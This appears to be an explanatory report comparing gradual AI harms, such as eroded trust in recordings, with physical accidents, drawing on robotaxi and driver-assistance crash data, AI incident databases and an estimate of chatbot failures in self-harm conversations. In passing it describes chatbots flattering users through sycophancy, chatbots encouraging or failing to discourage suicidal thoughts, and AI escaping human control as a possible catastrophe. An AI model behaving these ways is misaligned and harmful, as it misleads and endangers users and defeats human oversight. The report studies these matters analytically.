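# Slow harms from AI compared with physical accidents: public trust, manipulation, quality of life and wealth

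## What is a slow harm, and how does it differ from an accident?

Artificial intelligence can harm people suddenly, as when a driverless car hits someone. It can also harm them gradually, by making them doubt what they see and hear, steering their opinions, lowering the quality of their daily lives or moving wealth into fewer hands. A slow harm is damage that builds up over many uses or decisions, with no single event that shows it. An accident is unintended harm that comes from a system's failure and that an investigator can tie to a particular event. Regulators and insurers have long counted accidents, but almost nobody keeps a comparable count of slow harms, so any comparison of the two depends heavily on what each term covers.

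### Two cases side by side

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo robotaxi with no safety operator on board struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), recorded that the child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV during drop-off hours and, by Waymo's account, suffered minor injuries. Waymo also said the child stood up immediately and walked to the sidewalk, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026). Five days after the crash, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for a street full of children. Waymo says the car performed as planned, so even in this accident people dispute whether the system failed.

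The other case, in which AI tools have made convincing fake pictures, voices and videos easy to make, has no date. Help Net Security's *9 out of 10 people can no longer distinguish real from AI-generated* (2026) reports on a survey by the security company Malwarebytes. The share of adults who say they can no longer tell real content from AI-generated content rose from 66% in 2025 to 85% in 2026. Malwarebytes sells protection against online fraud, and its 1,500 respondents all lived in the US or four European countries, so the exact size of the increase deserves little weight. It is easier to believe the broader finding that many people doubt they can spot AI-generated content, because Pew Research Center's *AI images blur reality of Iran war* (2026) also reports that relatively few Americans are highly confident that they can spot AI-made pictures, videos and text.

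Suppose, then, that millions of people are each slightly less sure that any given recording is real.

| | The crash | The doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | One moment on a known date | Years, with no first day |
| Visibility | Police, a regulator and reporters knew within a week | Surveys may pick it up, if someone runs them |
| Number affected | One child | Millions, including people who never use AI |
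| Severity per person | Minor in this case, death in the worst | Usually too small for the person to notice |
| Traceable cause | One car and its software | Many toolmakers, forgers, platforms and news stories |
| Reversibility | Many injuries heal, death is final | Possible for each person, but nobody knows how to bring it about |

The last row doesn't separate the two kinds of harm cleanly, because death, the clearest example of a harm that nobody can undo, is in the accident column. But the cause of an accident is often easier to remove than the cause of a slow harm. NHTSA's file covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles, and if investigators find a software fault, one company can correct it in all of them, whereas no company or government has that kind of control over public doubt.

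### Accident, misuse and structure

Until about 2019, people who worked on AI policy mostly divided the dangers of AI into two categories. Misuse meant that a person used AI unethically, usually with malice. Accident meant that an AI system behaved in ways its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories direct attention to the last step in the chain of causes, either the bad user or the faulty system. They added structural risk, in which a technology causes harm by changing people's surroundings and incentives, even when nobody abuses it and it works as designed. One of their examples is the European railway network before the First World War. The trains ran as they should, but on one reading of the war's origins, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation.

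They tell the categories apart by imagining one agent behaving better. If a more careful engineer or a less malicious user would have removed much of the danger, the accident and misuse perspectives are enough. If the danger would have stayed about the same, the cause is structural. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope grew so steep may help more than asking what set the snow moving. Doubt about whether recordings are genuine fits the structural description well, since stopping any one forger would barely reduce it.

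A harm can have structural causes and still arrive suddenly, though, because "slow" describes only how a harm arrives. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's other main example is a car crash. In early 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a person, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that jumpy braking would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Competition and pressure within the company were therefore much of the cause, which makes the crash a largely structural harm even though it was a sudden accident.

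The most widely used classification today is similar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and international organisations, divides the risks of general-purpose AI (systems that can do many different kinds of task) into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks result from wide deployment across society and the economy, and the review discusses two, effects on the labour market and effects on human autonomy. The EU's AI Act uses the same phrase for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models, whatever the mechanism. An AI-assisted biological weapon could therefore be a systemic risk under the Act, but it would fall under malicious use in the report.

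They also warn that their categories overlap, and slow harms can fall under more than one. They place manipulation under malicious use, yet some of the mechanisms they describe don't require anyone to intend harm. For instance, training a model on human approval may reward sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. A single piece of bad advice from a chatbot is a malfunction, but bad advice given a little at a time to a hundred million people may also be a slow harm.

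### Who bears the harm

*Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) defines harm as a wrongful setback to someone's interests and sorts harms by who suffers them. If a biased face-recognition system leads police to treat a person of colour unfairly, that person suffers an individual harm. The harms to all the people the system wrongs in this way add up to a collective harm. Everyone, including people whose faces the system never scans, also has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, and damage to that interest is a societal harm.

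Smuha's account of societal harm explains much of the right-hand column in the table above. Such harm tends to appear long after people start using the system. A single use may be harmless, but repeated use causes damage. So many people and organisations contribute that none of them feels responsible. Smuha compares it to pollution, where one discharge may do little but the accumulated waste reaches other cities, other countries and later generations.

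Smuha gives three reasons why lawsuits work poorly against this kind of harm. People may not know they have been harmed, may find the loss too small to justify a case, or may have consented in exchange for something they wanted. The first two reasons apply to someone who has come to trust videos slightly less. In *Collective Societal Risks*, from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), the trade adviser Heidi Lund argues that EU rules also miss the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems, because they concentrate on technical risks, illegal content and harm to individuals.

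Smuha holds that societal harm goes beyond the sum of harms to individuals. Someone who thinks that only the quality of people's lives matters could reply that inequality is bad because it makes people's lives worse. Societal harm would then be a sum of individual harms, but the sum would have to include many people who never used the AI system. This disagreement in moral philosophy has a limited effect on measurement, because on either view a study that looks only at the system's users will miss some of the harm.

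### Everyday accidents, sudden catastrophes and slow harms

The word "accident" can cover both everyday physical accidents and sudden catastrophes. Everyday accidents, such as robotaxi collisions, are fairly frequent and limited in size, and researchers can estimate their rate from records. Sudden catastrophes, such as a pandemic that someone starts with AI's help or an AI system escaping human control, are rare or have never happened, and one of them could kill an enormous number of people. The most extreme are existential catastrophes, which Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, defines in the philosopher Toby Ord's words as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Human extinction is the standard example, and a permanent worldwide dictatorship would also qualify.

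Showing that the slow harms of AI outweigh all robotaxi injuries a hundred times over would be important, but it wouldn't help us compare slow harms with catastrophes. An event with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing 100 million people has an expected toll of 100,000 deaths a year, yet in nearly every year the recorded toll is zero. We can't tell from crash statistics whether such a risk exists. Anyone who wants to rank slow harms above catastrophes has to argue about how likely catastrophes are and whether slow harms could lead to one, which Bales thinks plausible enough to investigate.

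### Trust and trustworthiness

Four kinds of trust matter for AI. People can trust AI systems, for example by acting on a chatbot's answer without checking it, and they can trust the companies that build those systems. They can also have institutional trust, which is confidence in bodies such as governments, courts and news media, and social trust, which is the belief that most other people can be trusted. These can change independently, so someone may rely on a chatbot more each month while believing newspapers less.

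Something is trustworthy if it deserves the reliance people place in it. A fall in trust does harm only if that trust was deserved, and is an improvement if people trusted too much. Bengio and colleagues describe automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough scrutiny, and cite an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. A little more distrust would probably have improved their work.

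Much of the doubt about recordings looks justified. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which people often did no better than chance at spotting deepfakes (realistic synthetic pictures, video or audio), and one in which listeners took cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. Hany Farid, an expert on digital manipulation, estimates in CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026) that half of widely viewed online content is fake. If he is even roughly right, people who say they can no longer tell what is real are correct. The harm is that recordings are less trustworthy evidence than they used to be, and doubt is a reasonable response to that.

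The doubt also does harm when it spreads to genuine material. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of the conflict in Sudan, describes how the mere suspicion of deepfakes gives people a reason to reject true information that they dislike. Researchers call the advantage this gives wrongdoers the liar's dividend. In experiments reported in *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues found that the visual flaws of deepfakes, and other distortions, can lower a video's credibility. A shaky, badly compressed clip from a real witness may therefore lose some credibility because of other people's forgeries.

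People can come to doubt each other as well as recordings. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) examined comments on OpenAI's video app Sora and found users wondering whether other commenters were human. Some of those suspicions may have been correct, but the comments alone are not enough to tell. Trust surveys have the same limitation. The Jerusalem Post reported that trust in news across the 48 markets in a Reuters Institute study had fallen three points in a year, to 37%. Whether the drop is a loss depends on how reliable the news was, which the survey did not measure.

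### Quality of life

The broadest measure of quality of life is life satisfaction, a person's own rating of their life, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. This lets people decide for themselves what counts, but they can only rate what they notice. If a chatbot has shifted someone's political opinions without their noticing, they may feel fine and give the same rating as before, so it makes sense to look separately at health, relationships, work and autonomy.

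Autonomy is the least familiar of these. Bengio and colleagues describe it as the ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them. This requires motives that are one's own and not the product of deception, as well as the freedom and competence to act. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors became about 6% worse at finding tumours on their own after working with an AI tool for several months. The doctors lost some competence, but their patients may still have done better if doctor and tool together found more tumours than the doctor used to find alone. One part of quality of life can therefore fall while another rises, often for different people.

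### Exposure and net harm

Exposure is the number of occasions on which harm could occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. Net harm is the harm done by AI minus the harm that would have happened without it. If $E_1$ is the exposure with AI and $r_1$ the rate of harm per occasion, and $E_0$ and $r_0$ are the same quantities in a world without it, then

$$\text{net harm} = E_1 r_1 - E_0 r_0.$$

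An example with invented numbers shows how much each part matters. Suppose robotaxis drive 100 million miles and injure one person per million miles, for a total of 100 injuries. People hold 10 billion conversations with chatbots, and one in a million leaves the user seriously worse off, for a total of 10,000 cases. The rates per mile and per conversation are the same, so the hundredfold gap comes entirely from exposure. Now suppose that human drivers would have injured 300 people over the same miles, and that 9,000 of the chatbot users would have come to the same harm through bad advice from websites or friends. The net harm is then −200 for the robotaxis, meaning that they prevented 200 injuries, and +1,000 for the chatbots. If cheap rides increase exposure by leading people to travel another 50 million miles, the robotaxis injure 150 people and their net harm becomes −150.

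Real figures rarely come with an estimate of what would have happened without the AI. Bengio and colleagues report that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 490,000 of 700 million, show signs of an acute mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania. This figure measures exposure, meaning how many people in that condition talk to the system in a given week. Many of them would have been in crisis anyway, and the same review finds no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health problem. The net harm could be large, close to zero, or negative if the conversations help more people than they hurt.

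Bales applies the same subtraction to accidents. Machines and people caused accidents long before AI, so AI makes matters worse only if it causes more accidental harm than whatever it replaces. He sees two ways that could happen. To save money, companies might deploy a system that makes more mistakes than a human. Or they might deploy one that makes fewer mistakes but is part of a large, connected network, where a single failure can bring down the whole system. A low past accident rate is good evidence against the first possibility but much weaker evidence against the second.

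## How much physical harm do AI accidents cause?

Self-driving cars are the case in which researchers can best estimate net harm, because police and regulators have counted ordinary road crashes for decades.

### Robotaxis and human drivers

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's robotaxis with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. The study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes serious enough to normally be reported to the police. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower. At the human rate, the same driving would have produced about 203 crashes, so the net effect was about 139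 fewer crashes.

The two sets of crashes were hard to compare because companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage to NHTSA during those years, while ordinary drivers often report nothing. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that weren't really crashes, then read the descriptions of the remaining 736, from Waymo and other companies. They judged that a reasonable person would have called the police in only 22% of them. A crash in which an airbag went off counted, but one in which somebody complained of pain and then left usually did not.

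Judgments like these could make Waymo look safer than it is. But the human figures leave out crashes that drivers didn't report, which IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts at around half of the total. Waymo's crash rate would match the human rate only if the researchers had wrongly dismissed more than two Waymo crashes for every one they counted, which seems unlikely.

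The results varied a lot by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where it had only begun limited service in 2024. The Austin figure is probably due to chance. Waymo's own figures now cover 21 million driverless miles in Austin and show 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, although injury crashes are a narrower category than the one IIHS used.

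Across all its cities, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, which is 82% fewer, or 841 crashes avoided. Waymo has an interest in reporting low numbers, but it publishes the mileage and the identifying number of each crash report so that others can check the calculation. IIHS used its own method and found an 81% reduction in injury crashes.

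### Is the human benchmark fair?

Waymo builds its benchmark from police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, leaving out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury crash rate, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would still be about 74%, rather than 82%.

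Streetsblog USA (2026) reports a different complaint, that the average human driver is far too low a standard. That average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so a robotaxi could beat it and still be worse than a careful taxi driver. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human drivers*, the head of the US association of state highway safety offices makes the opposite complaint, that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

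Both have a point, but on different questions. The average driver is a poor standard for judging whether a company has made its cars as safe as it reasonably could. Net harm, though, depends on who would otherwise have been driving. Waymo says no public mileage data is good enough to compare its crash rate with that of taxi drivers or sober drivers. The nearest substitute is a study of insurance claims by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

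Some robotaxi trips also replace a bus ride or a walk, which adds car travel. But at Waymo's reported crash rates, its cars would have to drive more than five times the miles of human driving they replaced before the number of injury crashes went up.

Excluding freeways may be a bigger concern than the choice of average, because a recent fault described in the recall notices appeared on freeways.

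*Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) describes a June recall after several Waymos drove past closed ramps into construction sites. In November, Waymo recalled 4,488 cars after its cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times, and it is keeping them off freeways until it has a repair (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). The 82% figure does not include any of that driving.

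### Deaths with driver assistance

Driver-assistance systems steer and brake, but a person has to keep watching the road. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reviews 956 crashes between January 2018 and August 2023 in which Tesla's system, Autopilot, was allegedly in use. Twenty-nine were fatal. NHTSA set aside 15 of those because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or had nothing to do with the crash, or the evidence was unclear. The largest remaining group was 211 crashes in which the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. Thirteen of these were fatal, killing 14 people.

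In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with sufficient data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact, leaving time to react. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive and that its name encouraged them to trust it too much. Tesla recalled the cars in December 2023 to address this.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, involving a newer Tesla system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). In these crashes, conditions such as glare impaired the cameras' visibility, and the system warned the driver too late or not at all. Tesla concluded that a later update might have affected three of the nine. In March 2026 NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation, covering about 2.4 million vehicles, and moved to a more detailed investigation.

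These numbers are small beside the roughly 40,000 people who die on US roads each year, but they are incomplete. Tesla mostly learns of a crash automatically when an airbag or similar device goes off, and airbags go off in only 18% of the crashes that police record. Ford had no way to learn about two crashes it should have reported, according to *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, a summary by the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents.

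Even a complete count of crashes would not give a crash rate. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, counted 1,493 crashes through June 2025 in which an automated driving system was engaged. But NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, under which companies report these crashes, does not require them to report how far their vehicles drove. The public record therefore includes deaths in crashes involving Autopilot, but no dependable estimate of how many people would have died over the same miles without it.

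### The school buses

A car can also behave dangerously for months without hitting anyone. US drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a fault that let its cars set off again too early after stopping for such a bus. Waymo said it had corrected the software in every affected car by November 17, 2025, but School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the school district in Austin had counted 24 violations by mid-January.

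One incident shows how hard it can be to say what failed. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin on January 12, 2026. The car sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop.

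In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, covering 2,895 Waymos. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA knew of had happened after the correction, and describes a Waymo that started moving while a student was crossing. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, and nobody has published a rate for human drivers in the same places, so we can't tell whether Waymos pass school buses more often than people do. None of these incidents is known to have injured a child, so they don't count against Waymo in the injury figures.

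### Factories and hospitals

The records for other machines are much less complete. Larry Layne, a researcher at the US workplace-safety institute NIOSH, searched federal records of deaths at work and found 41 that involved robots between 1992 and 2017. Most of those robots were fixed machines repeating programmed movements, and the records don't separate them from robots that use AI. There is also no count of the hours people spent working near robots, or of the injuries that robots prevented by taking over dangerous jobs.

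Harm from medical AI is even harder to count. Manufacturers send reports of malfunctions to the US Food and Drug Administration, and David Lyell and colleagues found 266 safety events involving machine-learning devices in reports from 2015 to 2021. About 16% involved harm to a patient. But these reports can miss harm, because nobody may file one when an AI tool overlooks a tumour and the doctor agrees with it. They also leave out benefits, such as when the tool finds a tumour that the doctor would have missed.

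There is no reliable worldwide count of deaths and injuries from AI accidents. Public incident databases rely heavily on news coverage, which favours dramatic cases. None of the figures above includes deaths that families have linked to chatbots.

### Why a good average leaves large accidents open

Even 271 million miles is too few to tell whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Human drivers in the US cause a little over one death per 100 million miles, or about three over that distance. Waymo says it cannot yet show a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes.

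More miles will eventually solve that problem, but they do much less to rule out a failure of the whole fleet. Ordinary crashes are mostly independent of each other, so every mile adds some evidence. A bad software update or a successful hack could affect thousands of cars in the same minute, and for that kind of event the number of years or updates matters more than the number of miles. Waymo has offered driverless rides to the public since 2020. Suppose there had been a 39% chance each year of a disastrous fleet-wide failure. Six years without one would still happen about one time in 20, since

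$$(1 - 0.39)^6 \approx 0.05.$$

Nobody believes the chance is anywhere near that high, but the reasons to think it is lower are testing, backups and gradual updates. The crash record adds very little evidence.

In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco and caused a mild shared failure among Waymo's cars. The cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. So many requests came at once that the replies fell behind, and stationary cars blocked junctions until Waymo suspended its service. Trips on normal days would not have revealed this problem, however many the cars made.

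Infrastructure is vulnerable to the same kind of failure. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some in hospitals and airports. AI was not the cause, but if many hospitals or power companies came to depend on one AI model, a fault in it could spread in the same way. Bales worries about this kind of failure in connected networks, and a low rate of everyday accidents does little to rule it out.

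### Cruise and the cost of concealment

An accident can also do damage well beyond the injury. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked, struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

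The next day Cruise staff played a video of the crash to regulators. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, later found that the staff had relied on the video to show the dragging and had not mentioned it aloud, and that a poor internet connection had interfered with the video. Cruise also left the dragging out of its early statements to journalists.

On October 24 California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise halted driverless service nationwide two days later. Its chief executive resigned in November, and it cut about a quarter of its staff in December. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports, and it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false one. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi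 business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it, and cited cost and growing competition.

Concealing the dragging probably hurt Cruise more with regulators than the injury did. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had known for three weeks that a Cruise car had hit a pedestrian, but it suspended the company's permits only after learning about the dragging. The federal penalties were also for how Cruise reported the crash. But dragging someone is a serious safety fault in itself, so Cruise might have lost its permits even if it had disclosed everything. When a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, Waymo told NHTSA the same day. It faced an investigation but kept operating. The child's injuries were minor, though, so candour may not explain the different outcome.

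AAA, the US motoring organisation, regularly asks drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. The share who said yes rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in spring 2018, after the Uber test car killed a pedestrian and a Tesla driver died while using Autopilot. The share did not rise after the Cruise case. It was 68% in early 2023, 66% in early 2024 and 61% in early 2025.

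That is weak evidence that deaths frighten people more than cover-ups do. The same figure had risen 13 points between early 2022 and early 2023 without any single crash as prominent as Uber's, so a ten-point change may have several causes. In addition, AAA's question is about fear of riding in the cars, and a person can become less afraid of them while trusting the companies less.

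## How can slow harms be measured?

Slow harms don't produce police reports that researchers can count. The closest thing to a crash register for AI in general is the incident database, a public collection of cases in which an AI system hurt someone or nearly did. These databases help researchers spot new kinds of failure, but they are a poor guide to how much slow harm AI does, so estimating that requires other methods as well.

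### Incident databases

Anyone can send a report, usually a news article, to the AI Incident Database. Its editors group reports of the same event into one incident, which they define as an alleged harm or near-harm that involves an AI system. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) say in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that the database was modelled on the public catalogue that security experts use to track software flaws.

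The database held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) wrote *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. Just 123 named people had sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, and most contributors pass on articles they happen to read. The database's contents therefore depend heavily on what a small group of people read.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a more automated collection called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it draws on a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day. Language models pick out incidents, in which AI did harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Some are probably duplicates, because the monitor gathers articles about an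 event for only four days. If a lawsuit over a harm makes the news months later, the monitor can record that harm again as a new incident.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes incidents from the AI Incident Database (1,600 of them, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*) and uses a language model to sort them by cause, type of harm and severity. It collects no reports of its own, so any kind of harm missing from the database is also missing from the tracker.

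### Sorting and scoring harm

The tracker's categories come mostly from the taxonomy in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), written for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Tangible harm is harm that a third party can observe and verify, such as a broken arm, a wrecked car or a lost income. Intangible harm, which nobody can observe directly, includes psychological harm, discrimination, invasion of privacy and loss of trust. Some slow harms, such as a gradual loss of income, are tangible, but much of the damage to trust and autonomy is intangible.

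People agree much less about intangible harm than about tangible harm. CSET's reviewers considered a Scottish football match in October 2020 at which an AI-controlled camera kept mistaking the referee's bald head for the ball. Some people would call this an inconvenience for the fans watching at home, while others would say the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress and so were harmed. When CSET applied the taxonomy to the AI Incident Database, it recorded whether each tangible harm had happened or had only been possible. It dropped this distinction for intangible harm, partly because the reports rarely had enough detail.

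CSET also requires a direct link to AI, meaning that the harm would not have happened if the system had been absent or had behaved differently. This test works well for a crash but badly for a fall in public trust, where no single system makes much difference.

Hoffmann and Frase left the severity and spread of harm for later work. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the tool that now scores severity in the tracker. A language model first summarises the reports of an incident and identifies the harms. It then rates their severity in a separate step, without seeing the commentary in the original articles, because that commentary had led to mistakes. The tracker now has 13 categories of harm, each with five severity levels from negligible to catastrophic.

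MIT FutureTech used a closely related scale in a survey of experts and published its thresholds. Physical harm reaches the third level with a single casualty and the fifth with more than a million deaths. Financial loss reaches the third level at $1 million. The top level for malicious content includes a "global breakdown of truth and trust", but the scale has no numerical threshold for this.

Mylius does not claim that a given level means the same thing in every category, so the scale does not justify adding the scores together or treating one death as equal to a loss of $1 million. Early spot checks suggested that the severity ratings for about 20% of incidents differed from a human's by one or two points, with more disagreement in qualitative categories.

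A more basic problem for slow harms is that the tracker scores one incident at a time. Suppose a chatbot's poor financial advice costs 10 million people $50 each. The total loss of $500 million would be severe on the published scale, but each person's loss is negligible and unlikely to be reported. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* acknowledges that the scale does not capture diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as the displacement of workers.

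### Why news reports favour sudden harms

Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between a harm and an entry in a database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause and record it. The record has to reach someone who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the database's definition.

Differences at each step multiply. In an invented example, a harm with a 90% chance of passing each of six steps would get into the database about 53% of the time ($0.9^6 \approx 0.53$), while a harm with a 30% chance would get in about 0.07% of the time. If both happened equally often, the first would seem roughly 700 times as common.

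A fatal crash involving a driverless car passes these steps easily, since a regulator investigates and reporters write about it. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No applicant can afford to sue, no journalist notices, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has identified the pattern.

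The tracker's contents are consistent with this. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) used a version with 1,498 incidents, of which 567 fell under malicious actors and 314 under failures and limitations of AI systems, but only 42 under human-computer interaction and 24 under socioeconomic and environmental harms. The last category's share of incidents, less than 2%, doesn't measure its share of the damage from AI, because a gradual change in wages or in people's reliance on machines seldom produces an event for a journalist to report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, gives the same warning about emotional dependence and subtle persuasion.

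Slow harms are hard to fit into a list of incidents, even when editors want to include them. Paeth and colleagues use the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm helped the tax authority wrongly accuse thousands of families of fraud. Nobody knows exactly when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use, and it's unclear when the harm ended, because some families lost their children to foster care. Editors also have to decide whether to count the scandal as one incident or thousands. The database does include some harms to society as a whole, such as a report that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud mostly to people who already doubted the result, but it counts that as one entry, the same as a minor collision.

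Trends in the number of reports are hard to interpret too. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that incidents in the database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. An editor of the database told Booth that growing media scrutiny accounts for part of the rise. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that journalists may also stop covering failures once they become routine, which would lower the count. Either bias could be larger in a given year, so a change in the count doesn't prove that AI is becoming more or less harmful.

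### An estimate for chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues try to avoid these problems by estimating harm and exposure separately. They begin with a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. For example, they ask how many conversations there are each year in which someone in the US seeks support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them.

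No public source has that number, so they estimated it from other figures. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. About 18% of them were in the US, and ChatGPT's share of visits to the main AI services fell from about 75% to 60%. They used these figures to estimate that weekly US users of any chatbot grew from 34 million to 243 million. They then took 0.15% of each week's users and added up the results.

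The estimate of failures is based on OpenAI's tests of how its models respond in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. It assumes that ChatGPT gave an undesirable response 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% of the time in August and September, and 8% of the time from October, as OpenAI introduced newer models.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | about 4 million | about 12 million | × 3 |
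| Conversations in which the chatbot failed | about 2.4 million | about 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Individual cases in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 6 | |
| Individual cases in the OECD monitor | 1 | 3 | |

Total harm rose by a factor of 1.7 while the number of conversations tripled, so harm per conversation fell to about 0.57 of its earlier level (1.7 divided by 3). The paper prints this division upside down, but its conclusion is correct. Chatbots became safer per conversation, but the number of failures still grew because many more people used them.

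The databases contain only a few individual cases. There were more raw matches, including 77 in the OECD monitor for 2025 alone, but most were duplicates or articles about chatbots in general. For the AI Incident Database, a language model's estimate of harmful events in 2025 ranged from 10,014 to 110,025. Nearly all of the estimated events came from two entries about broad patterns, and a single entry of that kind can outweigh all the others combined.

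The two sets of figures count different things, so comparing them does not show that the databases miss 99.999% of the harm. The databases mostly record people who died or hurt themselves, while the estimate counts inadequate responses, most of which may have had no lasting effect on the user. The estimate also does not account for how many people would have received worse advice, or none, without a chatbot, so it does not measure net harm.

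The totals also depend on strong assumptions. Mengesha and colleagues apply a percentage published in late 2025 to every week of both years. They apply ChatGPT's figures to all other chatbots, including companion apps such as Character.AI, which are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users. OpenAI measured its failure rates on conversations chosen because they were challenging. Chatbots probably do better in typical conversations, which would make the totals of 2.4 million and 4 million too high.

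Some of these errors affect the estimated fall in harm per conversation less. The number of failures is the number of conversations multiplied by a failure rate, so a mistake about how many people use chatbots largely cancels out when failures are divided by conversations. But this also means that the estimate rests almost entirely on OpenAI's tests of its own models. If other companies' chatbots did not improve in the same way, the real fall was smaller.

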